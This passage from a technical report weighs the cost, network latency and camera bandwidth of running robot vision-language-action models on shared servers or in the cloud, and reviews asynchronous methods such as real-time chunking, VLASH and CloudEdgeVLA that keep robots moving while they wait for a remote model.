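However, the Thor fleet would have to use a smaller model, because a Thor is far too slow for DreamZero. The server would also use more electricity, though it would save the robots' battery power. Chiam and colleagues put the power draw of one GPU of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, at 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts. Shared among seven robots, that is 170 to 200 watts each, compared with at most 130 watts for a Thor.

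A fairer comparison uses a VLA that both the shared server and the onboard computer can run. Adamopoulos and colleagues calculate that Robion cuts hardware costs by a factor of about 6.8, because one $16,000 RTX 6000 Pro replaces 20 Thors at $5,500 each. Their calculation leaves out the rest of the server, the network, the computers that stay in the robots, and any spare capacity.

The next table includes them for 56 robots that run π0 and work 2,000 hours a year for five years. At 18 robots per card, the fleet needs four cards, so an eight-card server has four to spare. The estimate assumes $40,000 for the rest of the server, $30,000 for extra network equipment and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. It also assumes that a Thor draws 64 watts, the smaller onboard computer draws 25 watts and the server draws 6 kilowatts, and that the server runs only while the robots work.

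| Cost over five years | Thor in every robot | Shared eight-card server |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard computers | $307,900 | $22,300 |
| Four working cards | – | $64,000 |
| Rest of the server | – | $40,000 |
| Extra network equipment | – | $30,000 |
| Spares: three onboard kits, and four cards for the server | $16,500 | $65,200 |
| Electricity | $5,400 | $11,100 |
| Total | $329,800 | $232,600 |

The server saves about $97,000, or 29%. That is useful, but the hardware advantage has shrunk from a factor of 6.8 to 1.4. The saving is only about $19,000 a year, which would not pay for a full-time engineer to look after the server.

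Fairly small changes can reverse the result. At the Thor kit's price before July 2026, the onboard option would have cost $212,000, less than the server. A robot maker that buys 1,000 or more of the 64 GB T4000 modules pays $2,999 each. If that module runs the model fast enough, and its circuit board and cooling cost less than about $850, the onboard option is also cheaper than the server. Fortune reports server price rises for early 2027. These may not apply to machines with the RTX 6000 Pro, but if the cards and the rest of the server cost 15% more, the saving would fall to $72,000.

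A shared server saves more when many robots are idle, because it only needs enough capacity for the active ones. If half the fleet is always charging or between shifts, two working cards are enough for the 28 active robots, while onboard computing still requires a Thor in all 56. For small, slow robots, longer battery life can matter even more. If recharging takes two hours, a fleet of 56 Stretch robots could keep about 37 working at a time with 25-watt computers, but only 30 with Thors.

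Spare capacity is harder to compare. A broken Thor stops one robot, whereas a broken server can stop all 56. ROSA keeps models loaded on spare GPUs so that it can redirect robots to them immediately. Four spare cards in the same server protect against a failed card but not against a failed power supply or network switch. Splitting the eight cards between two servers would help with a failed power supply but require a second chassis, and the network would still need its own backup.

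Onboard computers are cheaper for a fleet of two or three robots, because the fixed costs of a shared server are spread over so few machines. Replacing a Thor kit with an Orin Nano kit saves $5,100 per robot. If a workshop spends $25,000 on one RTX 6000 Pro, a PC for it and a better network, it needs five robots to recover the money, or ten if it also buys a second PC and card as a backup.

### Renting instead of buying

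Cloud rental replaces the purchase with an hourly charge. The Next Web's *Your robot can't be smart, fast, and free. Evolution solved that already*, an opinion article, gives a simple way to compare the two:

break-even time = price of the onboard hardware ÷ cloud cost per hour for the same work.

After that many working hours, the robot would have been cheaper with its own computer. The hardware price here is the $5,100 difference between the two kits. If a rented GPU costs $3 per hour, a round figure chosen for the example, the answer depends heavily on sharing:

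| Robots sharing the rented GPU | Cost per robot per working hour | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | 1,700 hours |
| 7 | $0.43 | 11,900 hours |
| 18 | $0.17 | 30,600 hours |
| 18, but rented day and night | $0.73 | 7,000 hours |

For a robot that works 2,000 hours a year for five years, or 10,000 hours in total, buying a computer is cheaper than renting a whole GPU. Renting is cheaper if 18 robots share one GPU and the company stops paying when they stop working. A household robot that works an hour a day takes more than four and a half years to reach even 1,700 hours, so renting makes financial sense even without sharing, provided a GPU is available whenever the owner wants it.

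Some cloud services charge per request instead. At an assumed tenth of a cent per request, sending 30 camera images per second would cost $108 an hour and reach the break-even point in about 47 hours. Requesting two action chunks per second would cost $7.20 an hour and break even in about 700 hours. Consulting a planner twice a minute would cost 12 cents an hour and break even in 42,500 hours, which is probably longer than the robot will last.

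The same formula can compare renting with owning a server. The eight-card server in the example costs $168,000 without the network. Renting four GPUs at $3 an hour each costs $12 an hour, so the purchase pays off after 14,000 hours. That takes seven years in a factory where the robots work a single shift, or 2,000 hours a year, but about 19 months in one where three shifts keep them working around the clock.

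A rented GPU is usually farther away, which can reduce the number of robots it serves well. Adamopoulos and colleagues repeated their calculation with a fast cloud connection in place of a server in the building. With four cards and 24 robots per model, the cloud version met 23.6% fewer deadlines.

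## How much delay and traffic does the network add?

When a model runs on a server, the robot waits for more than the model. The time from camera image to action has six parts:

1. The robot compresses its camera images.
2. The images travel over a wireless link, such as Wi-Fi or 5G.
3. If the server is in the cloud, the images also cross a wide-area link.
4. The request waits in a queue if the GPU is busy with other robots.
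5. The model runs.
6. The actions travel back by the same route.

An onboard computer avoids the network delay but usually takes longer to run the model. A server is therefore faster only if the network and the wait in the server's queue add less time than its better GPU saves.

Jiang and colleagues estimate each trip over the network with a simple formula:

transfer time = base latency + bytes ÷ bandwidth.

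Base latency is the time even a tiny message takes to cross the network. Network speeds are measured in bits per second, so a size in bytes has to be multiplied by eight to convert it to bits.

π0's three camera images, at 224 by 224 pixels and three bytes per pixel, take up 452 kilobytes (KB). The totals that Jiang and colleagues report imply compression to about 47 KB, or 0.38 megabits. They assume that Wi-Fi 7 uploads 2,000 megabits per second (Mbps) with a base latency of 2.5 milliseconds, so the images take 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7 milliseconds. For 4G they assume 19 Mbps and 25 milliseconds, which gives 25 + 20 = 45 milliseconds. Without compression, the upload would take 4.3 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 215 over 4G.

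The return trip is quicker because an action chunk is small. π0's 700 numbers take up 1.4 KB at 2 bytes each, so sending them takes little more than the base latency. With the B100's 3.2 milliseconds of computing, the total delay is 8.4 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 73 milliseconds over 4G.

### Delay by location and network

The table shows VLA-Perf's results for π0.

| Computer | Connection | From image to action | Network's share |
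|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, onboard | None | 53 ms | 0 ms |
| B100, edge server | 1,000 Mbps cable | 3.8 ms | 0.6 ms |
| B100, edge server | Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 5.2 ms |
| B100, nearby cloud | Cable, then a fast wide-area link | 23.4 ms | 20.2 ms |
| B100, edge server | 5G | 27.8 ms | 24.6 ms |
| B100, edge server | 4G | 73 ms | 70 ms |
| B100, distant cloud | 4G, then a slow wide-area link | 273 ms | 270 ms |

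These idealised figures assume a steady connection at full speed, with no jitter, congestion or queue at the server. The nearby cloud result also assumes that the robot is connected by cable. Using Wi-Fi 7 instead would add about 5 milliseconds.

The distant-cloud case is pessimistic because Jiang and colleagues assume 100 milliseconds each way for the wide-area link alone. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so it could travel 20,000 kilometres in that time, halfway around the Earth. Real connections are slower because they take detours and pass through many routers, but a company can usually find a closer data centre. The remote set-up in *vla.cpp* (2026), a program for running VLAs on different kinds of hardware, had about 161 milliseconds of network delay.

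In VLA-Perf, the B100 needs 49 milliseconds less computing time than Thor, so it remains faster if the network adds less than 49 milliseconds. The difference was larger in the handover test by Pohland and colleagues, which used ordinary software. There, an A100 computed each chunk 84 milliseconds faster than Thor. An A100 reached over 4G would then be slightly faster than Thor, the opposite of VLA-Perf's result. Better onboard software makes offloading less attractive because it reduces the computing time that offloading saves.

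Jiang and colleagues found that splitting π0 between the server and the robot is slower than running the whole model on Thor, except over a very fast cable. In this split, the server runs the language backbone and the robot runs the action part, so the robot has to download the backbone's intermediate results. These take up about 15 megabytes, roughly 300 times as much as the compressed images, and downloading them takes 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 milliseconds over 5G.

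### How much does the delay lower success?

Pohland and colleagues repeated the tape-handover test on a DGX Spark, an Nvidia workstation that runs π0.5 more slowly than the A100. With a nearly ideal connection, the arms succeeded in 80% of attempts. Success fell to 70% when the researchers added a random delay in each direction, with a mean of 10 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds. With the same delay and an A100, it returned to 80%. The faster GPU may have made up for the time lost on the network.

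If each condition had twenty attempts, as in the onboard tests, the drop is two attempts, and two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 72% of the time. Detecting a ten-point drop reliably would take roughly 300 attempts per condition. The fall in obstacle avoidance from 100% to 80% under similar delays is somewhat stronger evidence, but with twenty runs each, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

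Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *VLALagBench*, with 200 simulated attempts per condition. They moved the target object at a steady speed and made the robot pause while it waited for each action chunk. When π0.5 had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second, a latency of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5%. Success at picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. With almost motionless targets, even 200 milliseconds of latency changed success by only a few percentage points.

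The plate moves one centimetre in 100 milliseconds, and the bowl has to land within three centimetres of the plate's centre. The roll of tape in the handover test lay still until an arm picked it up, so an extra 20 milliseconds or so should have made little difference, and chance is a more likely explanation for the ten-point drop. In *vla.cpp*, success also stayed at nine or ten out of ten attempts when the researchers delayed each chunk by up to two seconds, although so few attempts would reveal only a large effect.

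Wen and colleagues also compared four complete systems on the bowl-and-plate task, with the plate moving at 7.5 centimetres per second. Each system used the request timing that suited it best. The network delays are assumptions based on VLA-Perf, but the success rates come from simulated attempts.

| Computer and connection | Latency | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Thor, onboard | 73 ms | 84.5% |
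| RTX 4090 over Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared H100 over 5G | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| H100 in a distant cloud | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The RTX 4090 succeeded more often than Thor, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. This is the clearest evidence so far that offloading a VLA to a nearby server can improve its success rate, although Thor tied with the A100 when the object lay still. The shared H100 had lower latency than Thor but no higher success rate, because each robot could send it only five requests per second. Running the model in the distant cloud more than halved the success rate, even though the GPU there was more powerful than the RTX 4090.

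### Camera traffic

A robot can also send more data than the network can carry. Pohland and colleagues streamed lossless video from three cameras, each recording 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second. The three streams together took about 100 Mbps, which is more than the 80 Mbps that Jiang and colleagues assume for a 5G upload. A fleet of 56 such robots would need about 5,600 Mbps.

The researchers then compressed the video with H.264, a common format that discards some detail. This reduced the traffic to 12 or 6.5 Mbps but lowered the success of the handover task. They report that compression caused a loss of nearly 20% in both manipulation and mapping. Each manipulation setting had twenty attempts, so the loss there is about four attempts and could be chance. Training the model on compressed video might reduce the loss, but they did not test this.

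A model like π0 doesn't need continuous video. It needs new images only when it computes a new chunk, and it uses them at 224 by 224 pixels, about a sixth of the pixels each camera records. A robot that sends three images of that size twice a second, compressed as in VLA-Perf, needs 0.75 Mbps. At that rate, all 56 robots together would need 42 Mbps, less than half as much as one robot streaming lossless video. The images would still have about 2.5 bits per pixel, more than ordinary high-quality JPEG. Camera traffic is therefore an obstacle to cloud inference mainly for robots that stream all their video at full resolution.

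Stronger compression can take more time than it saves. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a neural network to keep the parts of an image that matter for the robot's movements, such as the gripper and the object. Encoding on a laptop processor and then decoding took about 125 milliseconds per image, compared with half a millisecond for JPEG. On a 100 Mbps link, JPEG took 1.5 milliseconds in total, so the learned method was more than 80 times slower.

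JPEG and the learned method were about equally fast at 1 Mbps. At 0.5 Mbps, JPEG took 447 milliseconds and missed the robot's 333-millisecond deadline, while the learned method took 140 milliseconds. The learned method could therefore help an underwater robot or a site with hundreds of cameras on one link. Kim and colleagues calculate that JPEG becomes slower when about 347 camera streams share a 100 Mbps link. Most robots on ordinary Wi-Fi are better off with JPEG.

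Mapping is different because the model uses a steady stream of frames. Pohland and colleagues mapped 59 kinds of object from full-quality video and counted how many of them the robot still found with less data. Each table cell gives the bandwidth and the share of those kinds found.

| Image size | 15 frames per second | 10 frames | 5 frames | 1 frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 480 | 20.3 Mbps, reference | 13.7 Mbps, 91.5% | 7.2 Mbps, 89.8% | 1.8 Mbps, 71.2% |
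| 320 × 240 | 5.4 Mbps, 84.7% | 3.8 Mbps, 84.7% | 2.1 Mbps, 79.7% | 0.7 Mbps, 69.5% |
| 160 × 120 | 1.7 Mbps, 81.4% | 1.2 Mbps, 79.7% | 0.8 Mbps, 78.0% | 0.5 Mbps, 72.9% |

Sending full-size images at 5 frames per second cuts the traffic by almost two thirds, but the system misses six of the 59 objects. On a very slow link, shrinking the images works better than sending fewer of them. At about 1.7 Mbps, the system found 48 objects with small images at 15 frames per second and 42 with full-size images at one frame per second. Since map updates are rarely urgent, a robot could also store full-quality images and upload them when network traffic is low.

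### Why robots on the same Wi-Fi slow each other down

Devices on the same Wi-Fi channel take turns. Each one listens until the channel is free, waits a short random time and then transmits. If two start together, their signals collide and both try again after a longer wait. More traffic therefore makes the delay longer and less predictable.

Pohland and colleagues measured the delay on a Wi-Fi 6 network while several devices replayed a robot's traffic of about 50 Mbps. They timed short test messages from another device that was otherwise idle. As they added senders, the messages' mean round-trip time rose from a few milliseconds to nearly 25, and the standard deviation reached 50 milliseconds. The network had no interference from neighbouring access points and used a central schedule to reduce collisions, so delays could be worse in a crowded building.

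With a mean network delay of 25 milliseconds, a B100 server would still respond much faster than Thor, taking about 28 milliseconds against 53 by VLA-Perf's idealised estimates. But with a delay one standard deviation above the mean, 75 milliseconds, the server would be slower. A robot builder therefore needs to know how long the slowest responses take, as well as the mean.

A better internet connection does not remove delay caused by Wi-Fi. *BLADE* (2026), a large study of Wi-Fi used for interactive video, found that the Wi-Fi link accounted for most of the delay even when the wide-area connection was fast and stable. Video stalls coincided almost one to one with 200-millisecond gaps in which no data arrived, each as long as ten π0 actions.

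Heavy camera traffic also uses up network capacity. In *CRADMap* (2025), a mapping project with mobile robots on a university campus, each robot produced 112 Mbps of images, but a single robot could upload at most 90 Mbps over the campus Wi-Fi. The researchers calculated that four robots could update their maps 3.5 times per second over Wi-Fi and 7.1 times over 5G. Both networks slowed down as more robots joined, so even 5G would eventually run short of capacity.

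### Private 5G and servers inside the mobile network

In a 5G network, the base station schedules when each device may transmit, which avoids most of the collisions that slow Wi-Fi. A company can run a private 5G network on its own site and connect a server directly to the network's core. The robot's images then cross one radio link and never reach the public internet.

*Beyond Link Quality* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured such a network at a South Korean research institute. A test message took about 9 milliseconds to go to the server and back, and the network added about 16 milliseconds to a request with an image. The next table compares a Jetson AGX Orin at its highest power setting with a server that had an RTX A6000, a professional graphics card. For the question, the server used a 7-billion-parameter model and the Orin used a 3-billion-parameter one.

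| Job | On the Orin | On the server, over 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Find objects in an image | 20 ms | 38 ms |
| Estimate the poses of people | 46 ms | 57 ms |
| Answer a medium-length question about the scene | 1,286 ms | 810 ms |

Offloading saves more time with heavier models. The network delay is too long to make offloading worthwhile for a job that takes the Orin 20 milliseconds, but it hardly matters for one that takes over a second.

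Other users of the server caused much longer delays than the radio link. With ten other clients, the median time for pose estimation rose from 57 to 172 milliseconds, and the time to answer a question rose from 0.83 to 10.1 seconds. The server handled one request at a time, so batching would have shortened the wait. A robot can also check the queue before it sends a request. In simulations with changing server load, robots that ignored the load got 40.4% of their answers too late. This fell to 23.4% when robots followed a simple rule and used their own model whenever the queue was long.

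The 5G modem can add a delay after a pause in sending. After pauses of 11 to 20 seconds, the next request took about 300 milliseconds longer in 62 of 105 cases, probably because the modem had gone into a power-saving state. After pauses of up to 10 seconds, this happened in only 1 of 180 cases. A robot that requests two action chunks per second would keep its modem active. A robot that consults a planner twice a minute would often incur the delay, but an extra 300 milliseconds matters little for a plan.

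A weak signal made the slowest responses slower but barely changed typical ones. When Shin and colleagues imitated severe interruptions at the edge of the network's coverage, 13 to 16% of pose requests took longer than 300 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% took at least two seconds. They created the interruptions in software with a stationary device, so the test did not include the handovers between base stations that a moving robot may experience.

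Delay varies widely between private 5G networks. In *ReDrone5G* (2026), a field trial with a remotely controlled drone, control messages on a private network took 67.5 milliseconds for the round trip, more than seven times as long as the test messages in South Korea. Their jitter was 24.3 milliseconds, compared with 11.2 on a public network. Video arrived sooner on the private network, after an average of 43.1 milliseconds compared with 77.5 on the public one. The two networks differed in radio conditions and design, so private ownership alone does not explain the results.

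Compatibility can be a problem too. *Removing Infrastructure Barriers in Human-Robot Collaboration Through Wireless Reconfigurable Cells* (2026) describes tests of factory robots on several 5G networks. An external modem worked perfectly on all of them, but the modem built into a sensor platform did not work well with two. A robot maker therefore cannot assume that a machine tested on one 5G network will perform equally well on a customer's network.

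Mobile operators can also put servers inside their networks, close to the base stations, which removes most of the wide-area delay. *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception* (Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi, 2026) tested this with a Unitree G1 humanoid that answered questions about its surroundings. An 11-billion-parameter model took 1,600 milliseconds on the server near the robot and 1,685 in the cloud, only 5% longer. Part of that difference may come from the hardware and software, which differed between the two sites.

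On the nearby server, generating the text took more than 85% of the total time, so a shorter network path could not save much. A 2-billion-parameter model on the same server answered in less than half the cloud model's time, though less accurately. For a robot that answers questions, choosing a smaller model saved far more time than moving the server closer.

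## How can a robot keep moving while it waits for a remote model?

A robot can pause while a server works out whether a door is open, but an arm that pauses before every action chunk works slowly and jerkily. Synchronous inference causes these pauses because the robot executes part of a chunk, requests the next one and holds its position until it arrives. If the robot executes 25 actions in half a second and then waits 150 milliseconds, it stands still for 23% of the time.

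Asynchronous inference removes the pause, because the server computes the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. *SmolVLA* (2025), the paper on Hugging Face's small model, describes a version for a robot and a remote server:

1. The robot stores the actions it has received in a queue and executes them one by one at a fixed rate.
2. When the queue falls below a set level, the robot sends new camera images to the server.
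3. The robot continues with the remaining actions while the images travel and the model runs.
4. When the new chunk arrives, the robot merges it with the rest of the old one.

### How many actions must be left?

To avoid a pause, the robot has to send its request while it still has enough actions to last until the answer arrives:

actions left in the queue ≥ actions per second × latency.

DreamZero's 1.6-second chunks contain 48 actions at 30 per second, according to *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), the paper that introduced the model. With a latency of 150 milliseconds, the robot uses 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 actions while it waits, so it must request the next chunk when it has at least five left.

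The second condition is that a robot that sends one request at a time needs chunks at least twice as long as the latency, because part of each chunk is already out of date when it arrives. For example, if a chunk has 10 actions at 20 per second and the latency is 450 milliseconds, nine of the actions were meant for moments that have passed. If the robot skips them, it has one action left, but it needs nine to cover the next wait.

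| Chunk | Actions needed at 50 ms | At 150 ms | At 450 ms | Longest latency without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero: 48 actions, 1.6 s | 2 | 5 | 14 | 800 ms |
| π0.5 on real arms: 50 actions, 1 s | 3 | 8 | 23 | 500 ms |
| π0.5 in VLALagBench: 10 actions, 0.5 s | 1 | 3 | 9 | 250 ms |

In SemiAnalysis's DreamZero test, no robot ran out of actions even though the p99 latency was 1.16 seconds. At that latency, a robot that skipped outdated actions would have only 0.44 seconds of each chunk left to use, so the result seems to depend on robots carrying out actions planned for an earlier moment. DreamZero's developers aimed for a latency below about 200 milliseconds, much stricter than the table requires, because they also wanted the robot to react quickly.

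Jitter makes it harder to decide when to send the request. *SmolVLA* uses the average latency in its condition for sending one, which would leave a robot short of actions whenever an answer took longer than usual. Using the longest recent latency is safer.

### Actions based on an old picture

A full queue keeps the robot moving, but the actions in it are based on an old picture of the scene. The table shows how far things move during the latency alone. The speeds for the person and the ball are assumed round numbers.

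| Moving object | 50 ms | 150 ms | 450 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate at 10 cm per second | 0.5 cm | 1.5 cm | 4.5 cm |
| Person walking at 1.4 m per second | 7 cm | 21 cm | 63 cm |
| Gently thrown ball at 5 m per second | 25 cm | 75 cm | 225 cm |

Staleness, the age of the observation behind an action, also grows as the robot works through a chunk. If it executes 25 actions at 50 per second, the last one is 480 milliseconds staler than the first. With a latency of 150 milliseconds, the observation is then 630 milliseconds old, and a walking person has moved 88 centimetres. Wen and colleagues give the average:

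average staleness = latency + (actions executed per chunk − 1) ÷ 2 × time per action.

In this example, the image behind each action is on average 150 + 12 × 20 = 390 milliseconds old when the robot executes the action. The average is the same whether the robot pauses for each chunk or requests it just in time to avoid a pause. To act on fresher images, the robot has to request chunks more often and execute fewer actions from each.

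Removing the pauses can still help a great deal. In one simulated task, an arm had to drop a package into a basket moving at 10 centimetres per second, with a latency of 200 milliseconds. π0.5 succeeded 48.5% of the time with pauses and 81.5% without them. The pauses had slowed the arm's approach by 34%, so it fell behind the basket. Acting on a slightly old picture did little harm because the basket's opening was 12.2 centimetres wide. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30% to 32% on the same task.

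Putting a bowl on a moving plate needs more precision, so the age of the image matters more. When the plate moved at 12.5 centimetres per second and latency was 50 milliseconds, π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time with asynchronous inference and a new request after every action, compared with 51.5% under synchronous execution. At 200 milliseconds of latency, asynchronous inference no longer consistently made up for the delay.

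Asynchronous inference can even reduce success more than pausing does. With an almost motionless basket and a latency of 250 milliseconds, success fell from 93% to 76% under asynchronous inference but only to 91% when the robot paused. After the first chunk, the asynchronous robot used only the second half of each chunk, where the predictions are probably less accurate. Pausing may be the better choice when the object is still and the task isn't urgent.

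### Making the new chunk fit the old one

Two consecutive chunks of actions can conflict even when each is sensible on its own. Because each run of the model starts from random numbers, the old chunk may take the arm around the left of a glass and the new one around the right. Switching immediately jerks the arm sideways, and averaging the two paths could send it into the glass.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, solve this with a method called real-time chunking. It treats the new chunk like a picture with a missing part that has to match the rest. Suppose the robot has executed 25 of 50 actions and expects the next chunk in 120 milliseconds, or six actions. The method divides the new chunk into three parts:

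- The first 6 actions are fixed, because the robot will carry them out before the answer arrives.
- The next 19 overlap with the old chunk. The new chunk should stay close to the old one at first, but it can depart from it more and more.
- The last 25 are entirely new.

At each denoising step, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one and adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. The model needs no retraining, but the extra calculation raises π0.5's computing time on an RTX 4090 from 76 to 97 milliseconds. To handle jitter, the program assumes that the next answer will take as long as the slowest of the last ten.

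The researchers tested it on two-armed robots, one fixed and one mobile. The six tasks included lighting a candle with a match, plugging in network cables, making a bed, folding laundry and moving dishes to a sink. The GPU was in the same building, on a wired network, and the total latency was 109 milliseconds for the fixed robot and 139 for the mobile one. The researchers also added 100 or 200 milliseconds to simulate a larger model or a distant server. They ran each method ten times on each task at each delay.

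The researchers mainly measured the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking showed no decline even with 200 milliseconds of added delay, while the robot that paused for each chunk did steadily worse as the delay grew. With either added delay, two methods that averaged old and new chunks made the arms swing so strongly that the robot's protective stop shut the arms off. Real-time chunking also finished sooner than the pausing robot even after the researchers subtracted the pauses, so it probably made fewer mistakes.

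This is good evidence that a robot can do delicate work despite more than 300 milliseconds of latency. But the objects stayed where they were unless the robot moved them, and the robot could retry every task except the candle task. The wired connection also had little jitter, with a standard deviation of about 3 milliseconds, far less than on the busy Wi-Fi network in the Microsoft study.

A later version moves the extra work into training. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first few actions of each demonstrated chunk and trained it to produce the rest. With a remote H100, total latency was 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method, and the robot built cardboard boxes and made espresso about equally well with both. The training covered delays of up to 200 milliseconds, so a builder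 who expects longer delays has to include them in training.

### Predicting where the robot will be

Real-time chunking makes the movement continuous, but the model still receives the position the robot had when it took the images. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun et al., 2025) replaces this with the position the robot will have when the new chunk starts. The calculation is simple because the robot already has the actions it will carry out in the meantime. If a joint is at 30 degrees and the three actions before the new chunk each add 2 degrees, the model receives 36 degrees.

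Current VLAs make little use of the position they receive, so the researchers also changed the training. They paired each image with the robot's positions at several later moments and the actions that followed each position. The model then had to use the position, because the image alone was not enough to predict the right action.

In Kinetix, a simulator of throwing, catching and balancing, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time with a delay of four actions, compared with 51.2% for switching to each new chunk without correction. On the slower LIBERO tasks, π0.5 scored 96.8% when the robot paused to wait for the model. With VLASH, it scored 97.2%, 97.1% and 94.6% at delays of one, two and three actions.

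The researchers tested π0.5 on real robots at table tennis and whack-a-mole, a game of hitting targets that light up at random. With VLASH, the robot returned 11 of 20 serves, while it returned none with the other three methods. In whack-a-mole, it hit an average of 28.8 targets per round with VLASH, compared with 11.0 with real-time chunking and 3.2 with synchronous inference.

These results are impressive for a VLA, but they are weak evidence for how well it would work from the cloud, because the model ran on a laptop beside the robot and the delay was only two actions, or about 67 milliseconds. VLASH also predicts only the robot's own position, so the model still uses the ball's position from when the camera recorded it. *FutureRTC* (2026) adds a prediction of what the cameras will show, which is much harder when a person decides where the ball goes next.

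Tang and colleagues also calculated how long a robot can take to react to a sudden change. In the worst case, the change comes just after the robot has taken its images. A robot that pauses for each chunk has to wait for that answer, carry out the whole stretch of actions and then wait for another answer:

longest reaction, synchronous = duration of the stretch + 2 × latency

longest reaction, asynchronous = 2 × latency.

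On an H100 with 23 milliseconds of computing and half-second stretches, this gives 546 milliseconds for the synchronous robot and 46 for the asynchronous one, which reacts almost twelve times faster. These figures leave out the network. If it adds 100 milliseconds to the 23 of computing, the times become 746 and 246 milliseconds, and the asynchronous robot reacts about three times faster.

### CloudEdgeVLA

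A robot can also correct for an old answer if it keeps a small part of the model onboard. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes CloudEdgeVLA, a VLA divided in this way. The 7-billion-parameter backbone runs on a server, while a small vision encoder and the action part run near the robot. The server sends back features, which are numbers that describe the scene and the task. The local part combines the latest features it has received with a current camera image and computes the next actions without waiting for the server.

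For each training example, the backbone processes the current image and one from up to 20 steps earlier. The local part always receives the current image, and it has to produce the same correct action from either set of the backbone's features. An old image doesn't reliably show where the gripper is now, but it still shows which object to pick up. The backbone therefore learns to supply information that stays useful, and the local part learns to supply the exact positions.

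The next table shows results averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks. The researchers varied the delay at random, up to the limit at the top of each column. Wen and colleagues use 20 steps per second for LIBERO tasks, and at that rate 40 steps take two seconds.

| Method | No delay | Up to 10 steps | Up to 20 steps | Up to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudEdgeVLA | 96.0% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 73.5% |
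| VLASH | 96.8% | 56.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.9% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 0% |

The comparison may understate how well VLASH can handle long delays. Its developers trained it on LIBERO for delays of up to three steps, and its zero-delay scores in the comparison match the published ones, so Peng and colleagues may have used it without retraining. A version trained for delays of up to 20 steps might do much better. CloudEdgeVLA's result at 40 steps is still notable, because its training covered delays of only up to 20.

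The local camera image and the training with old images both improve the success rate. On one group of tasks with delays of up to 10 steps, the success rate was 94.2% for the full system, 80.6% without the local vision encoder and 84.6% without the old images in training.

In a small test with a real arm, the robot had to put a toy bear in a box. In half of the attempts, the researchers moved the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching. With one second of added network delay, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts and VLASH in none. With 400 milliseconds, CloudEdgeVLA succeeded in 18 and VLASH in 9.

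Splitting π0 between a server and a robot was slow in VLA-Perf's calculations because the robot had to download about 15 megabytes before it could act. CloudEdgeVLA's features take up roughly half a megabyte, and the robot keeps working while they arrive. But the local part ran on a workstation with an RTX 5080, a powerful desktop graphics card. Nobody has measured it on a small Jetson board, so it is unclear how much battery power or money the split would save.

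The same idea can help a robot navigate. In *AsyncShield* (2026), a cloud model sends driving commands while a local program records the robot's recent positions. The program uses this record to adjust old commands to the robot's current position, and it uses a laser distance sensor to steer around obstacles.

### More answers per second, but no sooner

Asynchronous inference can greatly increase how often a robot receives answers, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each one. Jiang and colleagues calculated both the rate and the wait for π0 on a B100. In their asynchronous case, the robot sends new images before the previous answer has come back, so several requests are under way at once.

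| Connection | Latency | Answers per second, synchronous | Answers per second, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi 7 | 8.4 ms | 119.7 | 314.4 |
| 5G | 27.8 ms | 35.9 | 215.3 |
| 4G | 73.0 ms | 13.7 | 50.5 |
| 4G and a distant cloud | 273.4 ms | 3.7 | 50.5 |

Over 5G, each set of images takes about 4.6 milliseconds to upload, so the robot can send 215 sets per second, a sixfold rise in throughput. Each answer still takes 27.8 milliseconds. With the distant cloud, throughput rises almost fourteenfold, but a person can walk 38 centimetres between the moment the cameras capture a set of images and the moment the robot receives the answer.

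The extra answers shorten the longest reaction time somewhat, because the robot takes its next images sooner after a sudden change. Over 5G, a robot with one request under way at a time can take up to 56 milliseconds (2 × 27.8) to react. Sending images every 4.6 milliseconds increases throughput sixfold and cuts the longest reaction time by about 40%, to about 32 milliseconds. These are calculated figures for a steady connection, and Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the robot would perform better.

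Frequent requests also make a shared server more expensive per robot, because it can serve fewer robots. In the Robion test, one graphics card served 18 robots that each sent two requests per second, for a total of 36 per second. Two robots that each sent 20 per second would exceed that load. *SmolVLA* reduces the number of requests by skipping new images when the robot's joints have hardly moved, unless the queue is empty. This saves computing, but a robot that is standing still could be slow to detect a person walking up to it.

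### Which tasks can tolerate the delay?

These methods are good enough for slow work with stationary objects. Real-time chunking handled cables and laundry with a latency of over 300 milliseconds. Wen and colleagues tested a real SO-101 arm with latencies of up to 467 milliseconds, and it succeeded in every attempt with stationary objects even though it paused for each chunk.

According to *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), tasks with a lot of physical contact typically require each model run to finish within 33 milliseconds. The cable and laundry results suggest that this limit is too strict. The motors need a new target every 33 milliseconds, but a queue can supply those targets while the model takes ten times as long to run.

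Slowly moving objects are a borderline case. In one test, the SO-101 arm had to drop a small bag into a bowl moving at 5 centimetres per second, with a latency of 267 milliseconds. It succeeded in two of five attempts with pauses and in all five with continuous requests. A wide bowl and a predictable path make the task easier.

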